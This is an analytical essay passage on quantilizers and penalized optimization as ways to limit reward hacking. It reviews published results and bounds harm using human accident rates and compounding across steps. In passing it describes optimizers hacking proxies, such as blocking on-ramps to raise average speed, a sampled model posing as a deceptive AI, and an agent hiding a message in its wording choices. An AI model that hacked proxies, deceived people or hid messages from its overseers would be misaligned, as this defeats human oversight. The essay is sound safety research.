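Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested penalties on proxies they knew to be flawed. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes under ordinary driving. An optimizer raised the average speed by having automated cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited.

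They prove a lower bound on how much the true reward changes:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average ratio of the new policy's probability to the base policy's, minus 1, with the average taken under the new policy. KL divergence averages only the logarithm of this ratio, so χ² penalizes behavior that is very unusual under the base policy much more heavily.

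The bound also applies to quantilizers. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its χ² is at most 1/q − 1. Suppose there is a single decision, the correlation is 0.8, and proxy scores follow a bell curve. At q = 0.2, the top fifth averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean and the subtracted term is 1.2, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.25. At q = 0.1, the proxy gain is about 1.75 and the subtracted term is 1.8, so correlation alone no longer guarantees any improvement, though the quantilizer may still do better than imitation.

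Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on a policy's distribution of actions in each situation with penalties on its occupancy measure, which describes how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The difference matters when small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked close to the base policy action by action but pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

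The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | No penalty | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
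| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing without a penalty did far worse than the base policy every time, while optimizing with the occupancy penalty always did better than the base policy. For the language model, which gives a single response, the two distributions are equivalent.

This is better evidence about safety than the game results, because the proxies leave out things that matter. But Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty strength for each method by looking at the true reward, which designers would not have. Some of the base policies also came from models rather than directly from people. The traffic policy came from a model of human driving, and the language model's base policy was an earlier version of the same model.

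Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tried to remove the dependence on the true reward. They trained policies against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation, and chose the correlation setting by worst-case results. Their policies did better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues on worst-case reward, as expected since they were trained for it, and remained competitive on the actual true reward.

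Liu and colleagues also found a gap in the earlier method. The lower bound holds only if the policy never does anything that the base policy never does. The penalty should become enormous when the policy breaks this condition, but a neural network estimates the penalty, and Laidlaw and colleagues had trained that network too little. Some of their policies therefore still did things the base policy never did. More training greatly reduced this behavior. Liu and colleagues detected none of it in two of the tasks, but they warn that the network may have failed to detect it. An ideal quantilizer avoids the problem because it draws all its candidates from the base distribution.

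A penalty can also be too strong in unfamiliar situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that common neural-network imitators become more certain of their predictions away from the demonstrations, where they should become less certain. In the setting they analyzed, the penalty for disagreeing with the imitator grows with the inverse of its predicted variance. If the predicted standard deviation shrinks to a tenth, the penalty for the same disagreement becomes a hundred times larger. The penalty then strongly favors copying the imitator's prediction, which may be wrong. A different kind of imitator, whose uncertainty grows away from the demonstrations, fixed the problem in their robot simulations.

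The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Bakhtin et al. and Chang et al. average over the agent's own actions, so an action to which the imitator gives almost no probability draws a large penalty. The two driving papers by Cornelisse et al. average over the imitator's actions. Suppose an agent copies the imitator 90 percent of the time and otherwise does something the imitator never would. Its divergence is infinite under the first measure but only about 0.11 under the second. The second penalty may teach an agent good habits, but it does little to prevent rare, strange actions.

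### How much capability does a smaller q buy?

Keeping the best fraction q of the candidates is log₂(1/q) bits of selection, where each bit halves the number of candidates, and requires about 1/q samples. So q = 0.001 gives about 10 bits, and q = 0.000001 gives about 20.

The returns diminish quickly if proxy scores follow a bell curve. The top thousandth averages about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the top millionth about 4.9. Gaining that extra 1.5 takes a thousand times as many samples and raises the cost bound a thousandfold. A designer who filters demonstrations, as Carey did, gives up data instead of drawing more samples.

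Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a more powerful quantilizer is more dangerous because dangerous outputs and highly capable ones are both rare in the base distribution. A model that describes what a good person would do is very unlikely to take over the world, and also very unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Drawing more samples makes both kinds of output easier to find. With enough samples, the model might write as a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist, or as an extremely capable living biologist having the best insight of their life. It might also write as a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist.

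This is a strong argument about the guarantee, since the upper bound on harm rises with every bit of selection. Actual harm may not rise as fast, because some harmful plans score badly, like plan 8 in the trading example. But designers who could tell in advance which harmful plans score well would have little need for a quantilizer.

One commenter expected the statistical trade-off to matter less than whether the training distribution was safe. The commenter also suggested training a second model on the filtered outputs, so that the samples would have to be generated only once.

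Another proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that its idea of "pretty good" biology research gradually improves and nobody has to ask for superhuman research in one jump. But the cost bound compounds with each round. If each round keeps the top fifth and the model learns it perfectly, five rounds can make an action 3,125 times as likely as it was originally. Jermyn thought this might be better than asking directly for a superhuman model, but was not very reassured, because a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

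## Is ordinary human behavior safe enough for the bound to mean anything?

The cost bound multiplies the human rate of harm by 1/q. If people cause some harm once in a million tasks and q is 0.1, the bound limits the quantilizer to once in a hundred thousand, which may be tolerable. But if q is 0.01 and people cause the harm once in a hundred tasks, the bound allows the quantilizer to cause it every time. Statisticians have measured such human rates well for only a few activities.

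### Driving and nuclear plants

Driving is probably the best-measured dangerous thing that ordinary people do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) report *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 36,640 US traffic deaths for the year, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. That is the second-lowest yearly rate on record, after 1.08 in 2014. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, though the first quarter usually has a lower rate than the rest of the year.

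Nuclear engineers have a harder job, because serious failures by plant operators are too rare to count. They use human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people will fail at a task from simulator sessions, experiments, operating records and expert judgment. Many older methods lack a strong basis in data, according to *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021), a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The uncertainties are sometimes large enough to make the regulator's decisions less reliable.

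The Commission's guidance also suggests that analysts should not put the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence below about 1 in 100,000 unless they can justify a lower figure. Below that level, it is hard to rule out an unusual cause that makes several safeguards fail together. This floor limits analysts' estimates, and real operators may fail more or less often.

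The table multiplies both figures by 1/q. It assumes that the quantilizer chooses each trip, or each response to an emergency, as a whole.

| Harm | People | Bound at q = 0.1 | Bound at q = 0.01 | Bound at q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road deaths per 100 million miles | 1.10 | 11 | 110 | 1,100 |
| Road deaths over all US driving in 2025 | 36,640 | 366,400 | 3.7 million | 36.6 million |
| Chance that operators fail in one accident sequence | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

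None of the bounds for driving is acceptable. The US road death rate rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2021, from 1.11 to 1.38, and NHTSA describes the increases of that period as marked. To guarantee that a quantilizer would raise the human rate by no more than a quarter, a designer would need a q of at least 0.8, which would discard at most the worst-scoring fifth of human driving.

Choosing safer demonstrators helps only modestly. Massachusetts had 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, about half the national rate, and some of that difference must come from its roads rather than its drivers. Even if all of it came from the drivers, using them as demonstrators would only roughly halve the bound, while setting q to 0.1 would multiply it by ten.

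The nuclear figures are less worrying because operators rarely face an emergency. Suppose a fleet of plants has one emergency a year. At the floor, operators would fail once in 100,000 years. The bound allows one failure in 10,000 years at q = 0.1, which a regulator might accept, and one in a century at q = 0.001, which a regulator surely would not.

For common mistakes, the bound can be too loose to rule anything out. If a person skips a step once in a thousand attempts, then at q = 0.001 the bound on the quantilizer's error rate is 100 percent. A loose bound may still be acceptable where mistakes do little harm. If an employee's errors cost a company an average of two cents per email, the bound at q = 0.01 is two dollars per email, and some emails are worth that much to the company.

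### The effect of scale

At the 2025 rate, a nine-mile drive in the United States carries about a 1 in 10 million chance of a death, so about one death is expected in 10 million such drives. With q = 0.01, the bound is 1 in 100,000 per drive, which allows up to 100 expected deaths over the same number of drives.

The ratio of 100 to 1 doesn't depend on the number of drives. Scale matters because AI systems may do far more of a task than people ever did, and because society cares about total harm. Suppose the quantilizer will perform n tasks, people cause an average harm of k per task, and the public will tolerate a total expected harm of B. To guarantee that the total stays within B, designers need:

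q ≥ n × k / B.

With 10 million drives and a tolerance of ten deaths, q can be as low as 0.1. If cheap AI drivers increase the number of drives to 100 million and the tolerance stays at ten, q has to be 1, which is plain imitation. The growth in use leaves no room for optimization, even though each drive is as safe as before.

For a harm that can happen only once, such as the collapse of a financial system, designers would care about how soon it happens. If tasks are independent and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing the harm, the chance that it has happened reaches 50% after about 6.9 million tasks. If each task has a 1 in 100,000 chance, it reaches 50% after about 69,000 tasks, which a widely used AI service could complete in a morning.

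Errors on different tasks may not be independent. A thousand human drivers will react to a confusing road sign in many different ways, while a thousand copies of one model share a tendency to misread it. Such correlation doesn't change the expected number of deaths, but it may concentrate them in a few large disasters instead of many separate accidents.

Such low rates are also hard to establish. To be 95 percent confident that people cause a harm less than once in 10 million tasks, a designer needs about 30 million recorded tasks with no harm. American drivers cover the equivalent of roughly 40 million nine-mile trips every hour, so there is ample data for driving, but few other jobs have records that large. If the estimate of k is ten times too low, the calculated bound will be too.

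### When does the worst case happen?

A quantilizer may stay far below the bound, and a short formula gives the distance. Let h be the share of all human harm that comes from the top-scoring fraction q of actions. The quantilizer's expected harm is then exactly:

h × k / q.

This equals the bound only if h = 1. If harm is unrelated to the score, then h = q and the quantilizer is as dangerous as people. If harmful actions tend to score badly, it is safer than people. For the 10 million drives at q = 0.01, the expected number of deaths is 100 when h = 1, 10 when h = 0.1, and 1 when h = 0.01.

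Suppose that 5 percent of human trips are reckless and that they cause 40 percent of deaths. A designer scores trips by how early they arrive, and the reckless trips are the fastest. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then always drives recklessly, and its death rate is eight times the human average, or 8.8 deaths per 100 million miles. That rate is terrible but well below the bound of 110. To reach 110, the fastest 1 percent of trips would have to cause every death on the road, including those caused by drivers who fell asleep at a moderate speed.

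If the designer instead scores trips by how gently the car brakes and turns, and changes nothing else, the reckless trips drop to the bottom and the quantilizer never takes them. If gentleness is unrelated to danger among the remaining trips, the death rate falls to 0.69, lower than the human rate.

Recklessness raises the score whenever a precaution takes time or money and the score counts only that time or money. This is true of many targets a business would naturally choose, such as deliveries per hour or quarterly profit. MIRI's stock-market agent has the same problem.

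Selection can also favor dangerous behavior that has no direct effect on the score. Roads & Bridges' *Fewer People Are Dying on U.S. Roads, but One Dangerous Habit Persists* (2026) reports NHTSA's finding that young, impaired and unbuckled motorists are disproportionately involved in fatal crashes where someone was speeding. If drunk people are more willing to speed, a quantilizer that selects for early arrival will imitate more drunk driving, even though being drunk doesn't make a car faster.

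Designers can estimate h for a known harm, for example by ranking past trips by arrival time and counting the deaths among the fastest 1 percent. They have only the bound for harms nobody has thought of.

### What keeps people safe?

The harm on record depends on people's surroundings as well as their actions. Suppose doctors write one dangerous prescription in 10,000, and pharmacists catch 99 out of 100 of them. Hospital records will show one injured patient per million prescriptions. A designer who reads those records and sets q = 0.01 will expect at most one injury per 10,000 prescriptions. If the quantilizer's prescriptions go straight to patients, the bound is actually one per 100.

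The bound still holds here. The average hidden cost k depends on what happens after an action, and removing the pharmacist made k a hundred times larger.

Road deaths show how quickly surroundings can change a rate. In the second quarter of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans drove about a quarter fewer miles than a year earlier, according to NHTSA. Almost as many died on the roads, and the death rate per mile rose by 31 percent. We can't tell from the totals how much of this came from emptier roads, weaker policing or a different mix of drivers, but a designer who had measured k in 2019 would have had the wrong value within a year.

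Nuclear engineers expect human error rates to depend on conditions. Xing and colleagues sort their evidence on human error by 20 kinds of conditions, including how familiar the situation is, how complete the information is, and whether the operator is tired, short-staffed or pressed for time. They also note that many conventional methods lack the data to estimate error rates for newer technology such as digital controls. If analysts hesitate to apply a human error rate from one control room to another, they should be much more hesitant to apply it to a machine.

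Law protects the public in two ways, and a quantilizer automatically inherits only the first. Fear of prison makes people less likely to commit fraud, so fraud is rarer in the demonstrations, and an imitator can copy that restraint even if it doesn't fear prison. Police and auditors also catch people partway through a fraud and limit the damage. Imitation doesn't reproduce this second protection, so someone has to provide it separately for the quantilizer.

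Behavior that is safe at human speed can be dangerous when an agent performs it faster. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents from human feedback, observes that imitators usually outperform people by carrying out human action sequences faster and more reliably. A trader who makes a bad bet may see the losses and stop, or a manager may step in. An agent that makes the same bets a thousand times faster can lose a thousand times as much before the manager steps in.

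People also act separately, which limits what any one of them can do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that human groups are held back by slow speech and writing, and by the difficulty of coordinating people who are all different. These limits also reduce the harm people can do. One trader who sells everything on a rumor barely moves the market, but ten thousand copies of that trader selling in the same second could cause a crash. Nothing in the original trader's record would reveal this danger, because the harm comes from many copies acting at once.

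The same agenda on reward modeling optimistically states that an agent that imitates aligned human behavior well enough should be aligned too. That seems right if the agent also takes over the human's position, with the same permissions and the same people checking its work. Designers can arrange much of this by slowing the system down, capping the size of its trades, or keeping the pharmacist. In some ways, software is easier to supervise than an employee, since engineers can log everything it does.

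But these measures give up some of the speed and scale that made the system attractive. A designer who relies on a human record should therefore say which human limits the quantilizer will keep, and raise the estimate of k to account for the ones it will lose.

### Human safety problems

Even with every institution in place, people may behave well only in familiar conditions. The Issawiki entry *Human safety problem* defines the term as the human counterpart of an AI safety problem. Just as a cleaning robot trained in a factory may behave dangerously in an office, a person may behave badly in a situation their life hasn't prepared them for. The entry quotes a description of a human as a badly designed AI that has merely "passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs."

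Wei Dai set out this concern in two posts from December 2018, which LessWrong lists on its topic page *Human-AI Safety*. He argued that researchers shouldn't assume humans are safe and ask only whether an AI preserves that safety. Our values may make sense in a small range of situations and give nearly random answers outside it.

One of his examples is a player who discovers that a computer game has evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May the player switch the game off? Does it help to save the game first, if the player never intends to resume it? Does it matter if identical creatures exist in other copies of the game? Even someone with a spotless record can lack reliable answers to these questions. If designers asked a quantilizer to handle the case, its base distribution would contain varied, untested human guesses, and it would use the proxy to choose among them.

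Dai also worried that helpful AI systems would push people into such situations. The systems might give people power faster than they could mature morally, invent irresistible entertainments, or produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments. This would affect any quantilizer that engineers keep retraining on new human behavior, because AI would already have changed the later demonstrators, and earlier measurements of human safety would no longer apply to them.

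One reply was that gut instincts act as a safety check on reasoning. A person whose grand theory of society implies that a whole class of people should be killed may still feel that this must be wrong. Dai answered that instincts learned from a narrow range of experience can't be trusted outside it, though he later suggested that intuition and reasoning should check each other.

Another commenter thought that explicit reasoning makes people more robust than the comparison with AI implies. Image classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to those they trained on, while human reasoning has worked in environments very different from the ones it evolved in. Dai agreed that reasoning protects people but doubted that it would still do so under much stronger pressure, since people already fall for cults and conspiracy theories.

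The disagreement matters a great deal if a quantilizer is meant to do something new, but less if it does routine work. We can trust a person who has processed insurance claims for 20 years without settling questions about sentient video games.

Dai suggested relying instead on idealized humans, such as simulated people living in a safe and supportive environment who could take on new experiences when they felt ready. The base distribution would then be the choices those people would make. This might well be safer than copying people under pressure, but it loses the main advantage of human data because nobody has accident statistics for idealized humans.

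A commenter quoted on Issawiki suspects that human friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with others of similar power, and that it often breaks down when someone gains a lot of power. If so, a faithful imitator of humans would become less friendly as its power grew. The claim is too sweeping as a description of everyone, but designers should still look at how people behave when they hold the kind of power the quantilizer will have. For a quantilizer that will control a national power grid, that means studying people who control power grids, and there are far fewer examples of that than of everyday behavior such as driving to work.

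Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that a useful AI needs to follow instructions and reject dangerous options in the situations it actually encounters, but doesn't need motives that anyone would trust with the whole future. He accepts that human-like motives with even small flaws could be disastrous under extreme optimization. A quantilizer with a large q in a restricted job fits Carlsmith's standard fairly well, because it optimizes only mildly and its designers control much of what it encounters. It fits less well as q shrinks and the job widens.

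### Nobody has caused human extinction

People have fought world wars and built thousands of nuclear weapons, but no one has caused human extinction. Carlsmith points out that humans don't perfectly share each other's values and generally resist being killed or brainwashed, but they aren't currently trying to kill everyone.

It would help a quantilizer greatly if the demonstrators had exactly zero probability of taking a harmful action, because zero divided by q is still zero. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* makes a similar argument for agents penalized for departing from an imitator. If the demonstrators never attempt something, a penalty based on a sufficiently cautious model of them could stop even a superhuman planner from doing it.

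That argument requires that people never *attempt* the thing, not just that they never succeeded. A failed attempt at mass murder appears in a record of outcomes as a small harm, but a more capable agent that copied the attempt might succeed.

The fact that no human decision has caused extinction also doesn't show that the probability is zero. Suppose about 100 billion people have lived and each made a million decisions. If all those decisions were comparable, we could be 95 percent confident that the chance of extinction per decision was below 3 in 100 quadrillion. Even at q = 0.001, the bound would be only 3 in 100 trillion per decision.

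But the decisions aren't comparable, because almost none of those people could have caused extinction if they had tried. If 1,000 people have had the means, and each counts as one trial, the same calculation shows only that the chance per person is below about 0.3 percent. At q = 0.01, the bound is 30 percent.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, argues that a natural extinction in the next century is unlikely because nature has changed little in 10,000 years and has not wiped out humanity in any of those 100 centuries. The survey concludes that if extinction does come within a century, human activity will almost certainly have caused it. The long record is much less reassuring about human activity because human technology, unlike nature, has not stayed much the same.

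Even if the risk of catastrophe is constant, 100 centuries without one only let us conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk is below about 3 percent per century. The record is also biased, because nobody would be around to study a history that ended in extinction.

Millions of people could also cause extinction together, each adding a little to the danger while behaving normally. The survey quotes an argument that preventing extinction is a market failure, because an individual who pays to reduce the risk gets no noticeable benefit. A search for one person responsible would find nobody, and an imitator would learn the normal behavior that added to the danger.

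The human record can support a bound on extinction risk for work that resembles what huge numbers of people have already done with similar tools, such as processing claims or driving to the shops. It can't support one for new technology, or for ordinary actions that become dangerous when a million copies of the quantilizer perform them together.

This gap matters because the possible harm is so large. If extinction counts as eight billion deaths, a chance of one in 80 quadrillion per task adds as much to the average hidden cost as the risk of death on a nine-mile drive. It would be silly to worry about driving causing extinction, but no record of past work at a laboratory that engineers viruses is long enough to rule out a chance that small. The cost bound for the laboratory's work therefore multiplies an unknown number.

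## If every step looks human, is the whole plan human?

The bounds on road deaths apply to a quantilizer that picks a whole trip at once. But driving involves hundreds of small choices, and an agent that quantilizes each one separately can put together a trip that no person would drive.

A designer can apply the fraction q to a single action, to every action in a sequence, to whole trajectories, or to whole policies (rules for what to do in every possible situation). The cost bound covers one selection, so if the agent selects again at each step, the 1/q factors multiply.

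### How the factor compounds

Write D(a | h) for the probability that a person takes action a after history h, meaning everything that has happened so far. The human probability of a trajectory with T steps is the product of T such terms, times the probabilities of the environment's responses. Quantilizing at every step multiplies each of the T terms by at most 1/q and leaves the environment's terms alone. So:

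probability under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q)ᵀ × probability under people.

With ten steps and q = 0.1, the factor is ten billion. Any trajectory made up entirely of actions well inside the top tenth becomes exactly that many times as likely. To hold the overall factor at 10, a designer would need a q of about 0.79 at each of ten steps, or 0.977 at each of 100.

Suppose a company has an agent pay its invoices, and the proxy utility is time saved. A clerk can take five shortcuts:

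- accept a supplier's new bank details by email instead of phoning to confirm them;
- pay before the warehouse reports the delivery;
- mark the invoice urgent so that it skips the weekly review;
- approve it with rights borrowed from a traveling manager;
- skip the next morning's reconciliation.

Clerks skip each of the five checks on one invoice in ten, for ordinary reasons. Any one check is enough to catch a fraud. But if a clerk skips all five on the same invoice, anyone who can send a convincing email can redirect the payment, and the average loss is $1,000. The table assumes that the skips are independent and that each saves the same amount of time.

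| Who handles the invoice | Average shortcuts | Invoices with all five | Expected loss per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 | $0.01 |
| Quantilizer over whole invoices, q = 0.1 | 1.9 | 1 in 10,000 | $0.10 |
| Quantilizer at each step, q = 0.63 | 0.8 | 1 in 10,000 | $0.10 |
| Quantilizer at each step, q = 0.1 | 5 | All of them | $1,000 |

Everything the last agent does is something clerks do every day. The two middle rows have the same overall factor of 10, but selecting among whole invoices saves more than twice as much time.

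Real clerks are safer than the table implies, because someone who has already skipped four checks on an invoice will probably get nervous. If such a person skips the fifth only once in 1,000 times, an agent with q = 0.1 skips it at most once in 100. But this protection depends on the imitator considering the whole history, and on the demonstrations showing what nervous clerks do. There may be no such demonstrations if no clerk has ever skipped that many checks.

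### When step-by-step selection is fine

Compounding across steps isn't a problem if each step's harm depends only on that step. If each of ten unrelated emails has at most ten times the usual expected harm, their total expected harm is at most ten times the usual total.

In such cases, selecting whole trajectories wastes opportunities. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a simple example illustrates a likely reason. Suppose a trader's daily profits are independent and follow a bell curve. The best tenth of 100-day records beat the average by only about 0.18 daily standard deviations per day, because good and bad days mostly cancel out. Choosing from the best tenth of the trader's options each day beats it by 1.75. If each day's hidden cost depends only on that day's trades, both methods have the same bound on total harm.

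Taylor's paper considers sequences of independent games in which scores and costs add up. Critics on AI safety forums object that games rarely separate this cleanly, and that a policy made of individually likely actions may be very unlikely as a whole. One researcher hopes that approximate separations will be enough. An agent could use them to generate promising candidates, then reject some at random so that the rest have the right probabilities. Nobody in that discussion had proved how well this would work.

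One participant in another discussion thought quantilization was safe as long as it amounted to a slightly "lucky" imitation of a human, but worried that repeated selection produces an intelligence with its own purposes that merely acts through human-like behavior. An agent that selects from the top tenth of whole days always has the kind of day a person has one day in ten, but an agent that selects from the top tenth at each of ten steps has a day that a person would have once in 27 million years.

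Another participant compared an agent quantilizing from human behavior to an exact copy of a person and thought both should count as aligned with that person, but suggested that confidence in this might fall as the agent quantilizes harder. Even a mild setting becomes hard quantilizing over enough steps. If an email has 20 places where two wordings are equally natural, an agent with q = 0.5 that always gets its preferred wording selects one email out of about a million possible ones. It could use those choices to hide a message in ordinary prose.

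### Selecting whole plans

The obvious way to quantilize trajectories is to have the imitator produce many complete plans and pick from the best. Robot controllers already do something similar. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) describes how they take a base distribution over whole sequences of commands, give more weight to sequences that score better on the controller's objective, and give none to infeasible ones. Its method also adjusts the base distribution to improve those scores. A human-anchored quantilizer mustn't do this, because its guarantee is relative to what people do. These controllers also usually replan as they go, and if a quantilizer selected again each time it replanned, the factors from each selection would multiply again.

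Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* describes a method that avoids generating complete plans. At each step, the agent multiplies the human probability of each action by the chance that a person who took it would score above a threshold, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the environment is deterministic, these choices exactly reproduce the distribution of successful human trajectories. Each successful trajectory is then 1/q times as likely as it was under the human distribution, where q is the fraction of human trajectories that succeed.

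This no longer holds when chance affects the outcome. Suppose the market falls on half of all mornings. After a good morning, 20 percent of traders reach the day's profit target by ordinary trading. After a bad one, the only way to reach it is a reckless bet that always pays off, which one trader in 1,000 makes. People reach the target on about 10 percent of days, so the factor should be about 10. But an agent following this rule makes the reckless bet after every bad morning, or on half of all days. People make it on one day in 2,000, so the actual factor is 1,000.

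The agent has no control over how the market opens, but it acts as though the day must end well. Carey's method of cloning the best-scoring recordings would have the same weakness in a game with a lot of luck. Kolb notes that the original formulation avoids the problem by ranking policies by their expected score, but doubts that anyone could break that ranking down into choices of individual actions. The original formulation also requires a distribution over human policies, and records show only what people did in the situations that came up.

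### Guarantees for sequential settings

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) avoids compounding by having the agent make a single random choice. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but in some states, called corrupt, the agent observes a different reward. The agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

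They assume that at most m of the N states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and remain in it, and that high rewards are common. Specifically, for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least (1 − δ)N states then qualify, and in the worst case m of them are corrupt and worth nothing. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least:

δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

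The best choice is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which guarantees a reward of at least (1 − √(m/N))² per step. If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with the best possible policy. Under the same assumptions, agents that maximize expected reward can lose nearly all of that policy's reward.

Most tasks don't let an agent collect rewards by standing still. Sampling from high-scoring policies instead may not help, because those policies may all lead to the same corrupt state by different routes. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the candidate policies to draw their rewards from separate sets of states, and favor policies supported by more states. The guarantee can be very weak if the agent spends most of its time traveling between rewards, and they describe the general agent as unsuitable for practical use.

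They tested the simpler agent on a small grid with one corrupt tile. With four good tiles, its average true reward was 0.67 to 0.77, depending on δ, compared with 0.009 for Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. With one good tile, the simpler agent averaged only 0.05 to 0.38. The grid has few high rewards, so it doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

The agent chooses uniformly among states, without using human data, so it is safe only if corrupt states are a small share of the high-scoring ones. With a human base distribution, safety would depend on how often people end up in corrupt states.

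In *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) and an earlier post, Vanessa Kosoy limits how often the agent visits each state. Kosoy assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It has finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities, and a hidden, nonnegative penalty for each state. Designers know only that the average penalty under a reference policy, such as a human's, is at most k.

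As in Taylor's theorem, the worst case puts the whole penalty on the state whose frequency has risen by the largest factor. If R is that factor, the guaranteed value of a policy is:

expected reward − k × R.

The *quantilal* policy maximizes this. Because R measures where the agent ends up, it captures an unusual outcome even when every step toward it is ordinary. In the invoice example, always taking all five shortcuts makes the state "all checks skipped" 100,000 times as common as it is among clerks. With k at $0.01 per invoice, the penalty for that policy is the full $1,000.

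If the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state. That policy may have to choose actions at random, whereas an ordinary optimal policy never needs to. Kosoy first showed how to approximate a quantilal policy in polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The 2018 follow-up shows how to compute one exactly, also in polynomial time.

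But the states have to record whatever makes a sequence harmful. If the company's software stores only "invoice paid", the formula treats a careful payment and a reckless one the same. Recording whether each of five shortcuts was taken requires up to 32 states, and doing so for 30 shortcuts requires up to about a billion. Kosoy's algorithm is fast relative to the number of states, but that number could be enormous for office work.

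### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

One critic called quantilizers a failure because, given a rich enough set of strategies, they perform about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only a few bits. MIRI had already considered restricting an AI's inputs and outputs and found it unsatisfactory.

Suppose the base distribution picks computer programs by flipping coins, so that an n-bit program has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ must then do at least as well as the best n-bit program, because that program fills the top 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution unless better ones do. Conversely, an optimizer limited to slightly more than n bits can match the quantilizer. In a fixed list of a few times 2ⁿ random samples from the base distribution, at least one almost certainly falls in the top 2⁻ⁿ, and giving its position in the list takes only slightly more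 than n bits.

The first half fails for a human base distribution, because people don't choose plans by program length. Suppose a 20-bit program would do something terrible. Coin flips produce it about once in a million tries, so a quantilizer with that base and q = 2⁻²⁰ could run it every time. If people would run it once in a trillion tries, a quantilizer with a human base and the same q would run it at most about once in a million.

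The second half still holds, but it is much less worrying. It means an optimizer choosing from a list of a few thousand human plans can match a quantilizer with q = 0.001. That optimizer is doing best-of-N sampling, which has its own cost bound. The optimizer also needs the imitator that generates the list, and describing a modern imitator could take billions of bits.

The equivalence also concerns only scores, and two plans with the same score can have very different hidden costs. So results for other distributions, such as the uniform distribution over outcomes in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, don't automatically apply to a human base distribution.

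A version of the argument does hold for human behavior. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ always does at least as well as the best plan that people choose at least once in 2ⁿ tries. For n = 10, it does at least as well as the best plan that a person has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing. This is reassuring if no plan with at least that chance is a disaster.

Quantilizing each step separately doesn't ensure that a human would be likely to produce the whole plan. Suppose an agent writes software one character at a time with q = 0.1, and a certain 1,000-character program would build a maximizer. Suppose also that, at every point in this program, programmers who had typed that far would type the next character at least a tenth of the time. If that character always scores highest, the agent writes the whole program every time, even though the chance of a person writing it could be as low as one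 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

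## What happens when demonstrators make mistakes or lack skill?

Even a quantilizer that selects whole plans will choose some flawed ones, because people make mistakes. Some mistakes are random slips, which differ from one occasion to the next, as when a cook who knows how long to roast a chicken forgets to set the timer. Others are shared errors, which most people make in the same way, usually because they believe something false. Many cooks rinse raw chicken to clean it, for example, which splashes bacteria around the kitchen. Demonstrators may also have low skill, doing a task badly because they haven't learned to do it better.

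Ranking by proxy utility removes an error only if the error lowers the score. Suppose an agent cooks chicken dinners and the proxy is the diners' rating. In this invented example, people burn the chicken 20 percent of the time and undercook it 5 percent of the time. They rinse it 70 percent of the time, regardless of how well they cook it. The quantilizer divides probability among dinners with equal ratings in proportion to how common they are.

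| Error | Share of people's dinners | Effect on rating | Share of quantilizer's dinners (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning | 20% | Lowers it | 0% |
| Rinsing | 70% | None | 70% |
| Undercooking, if diners can't tell | 5% | None | 6.25% |
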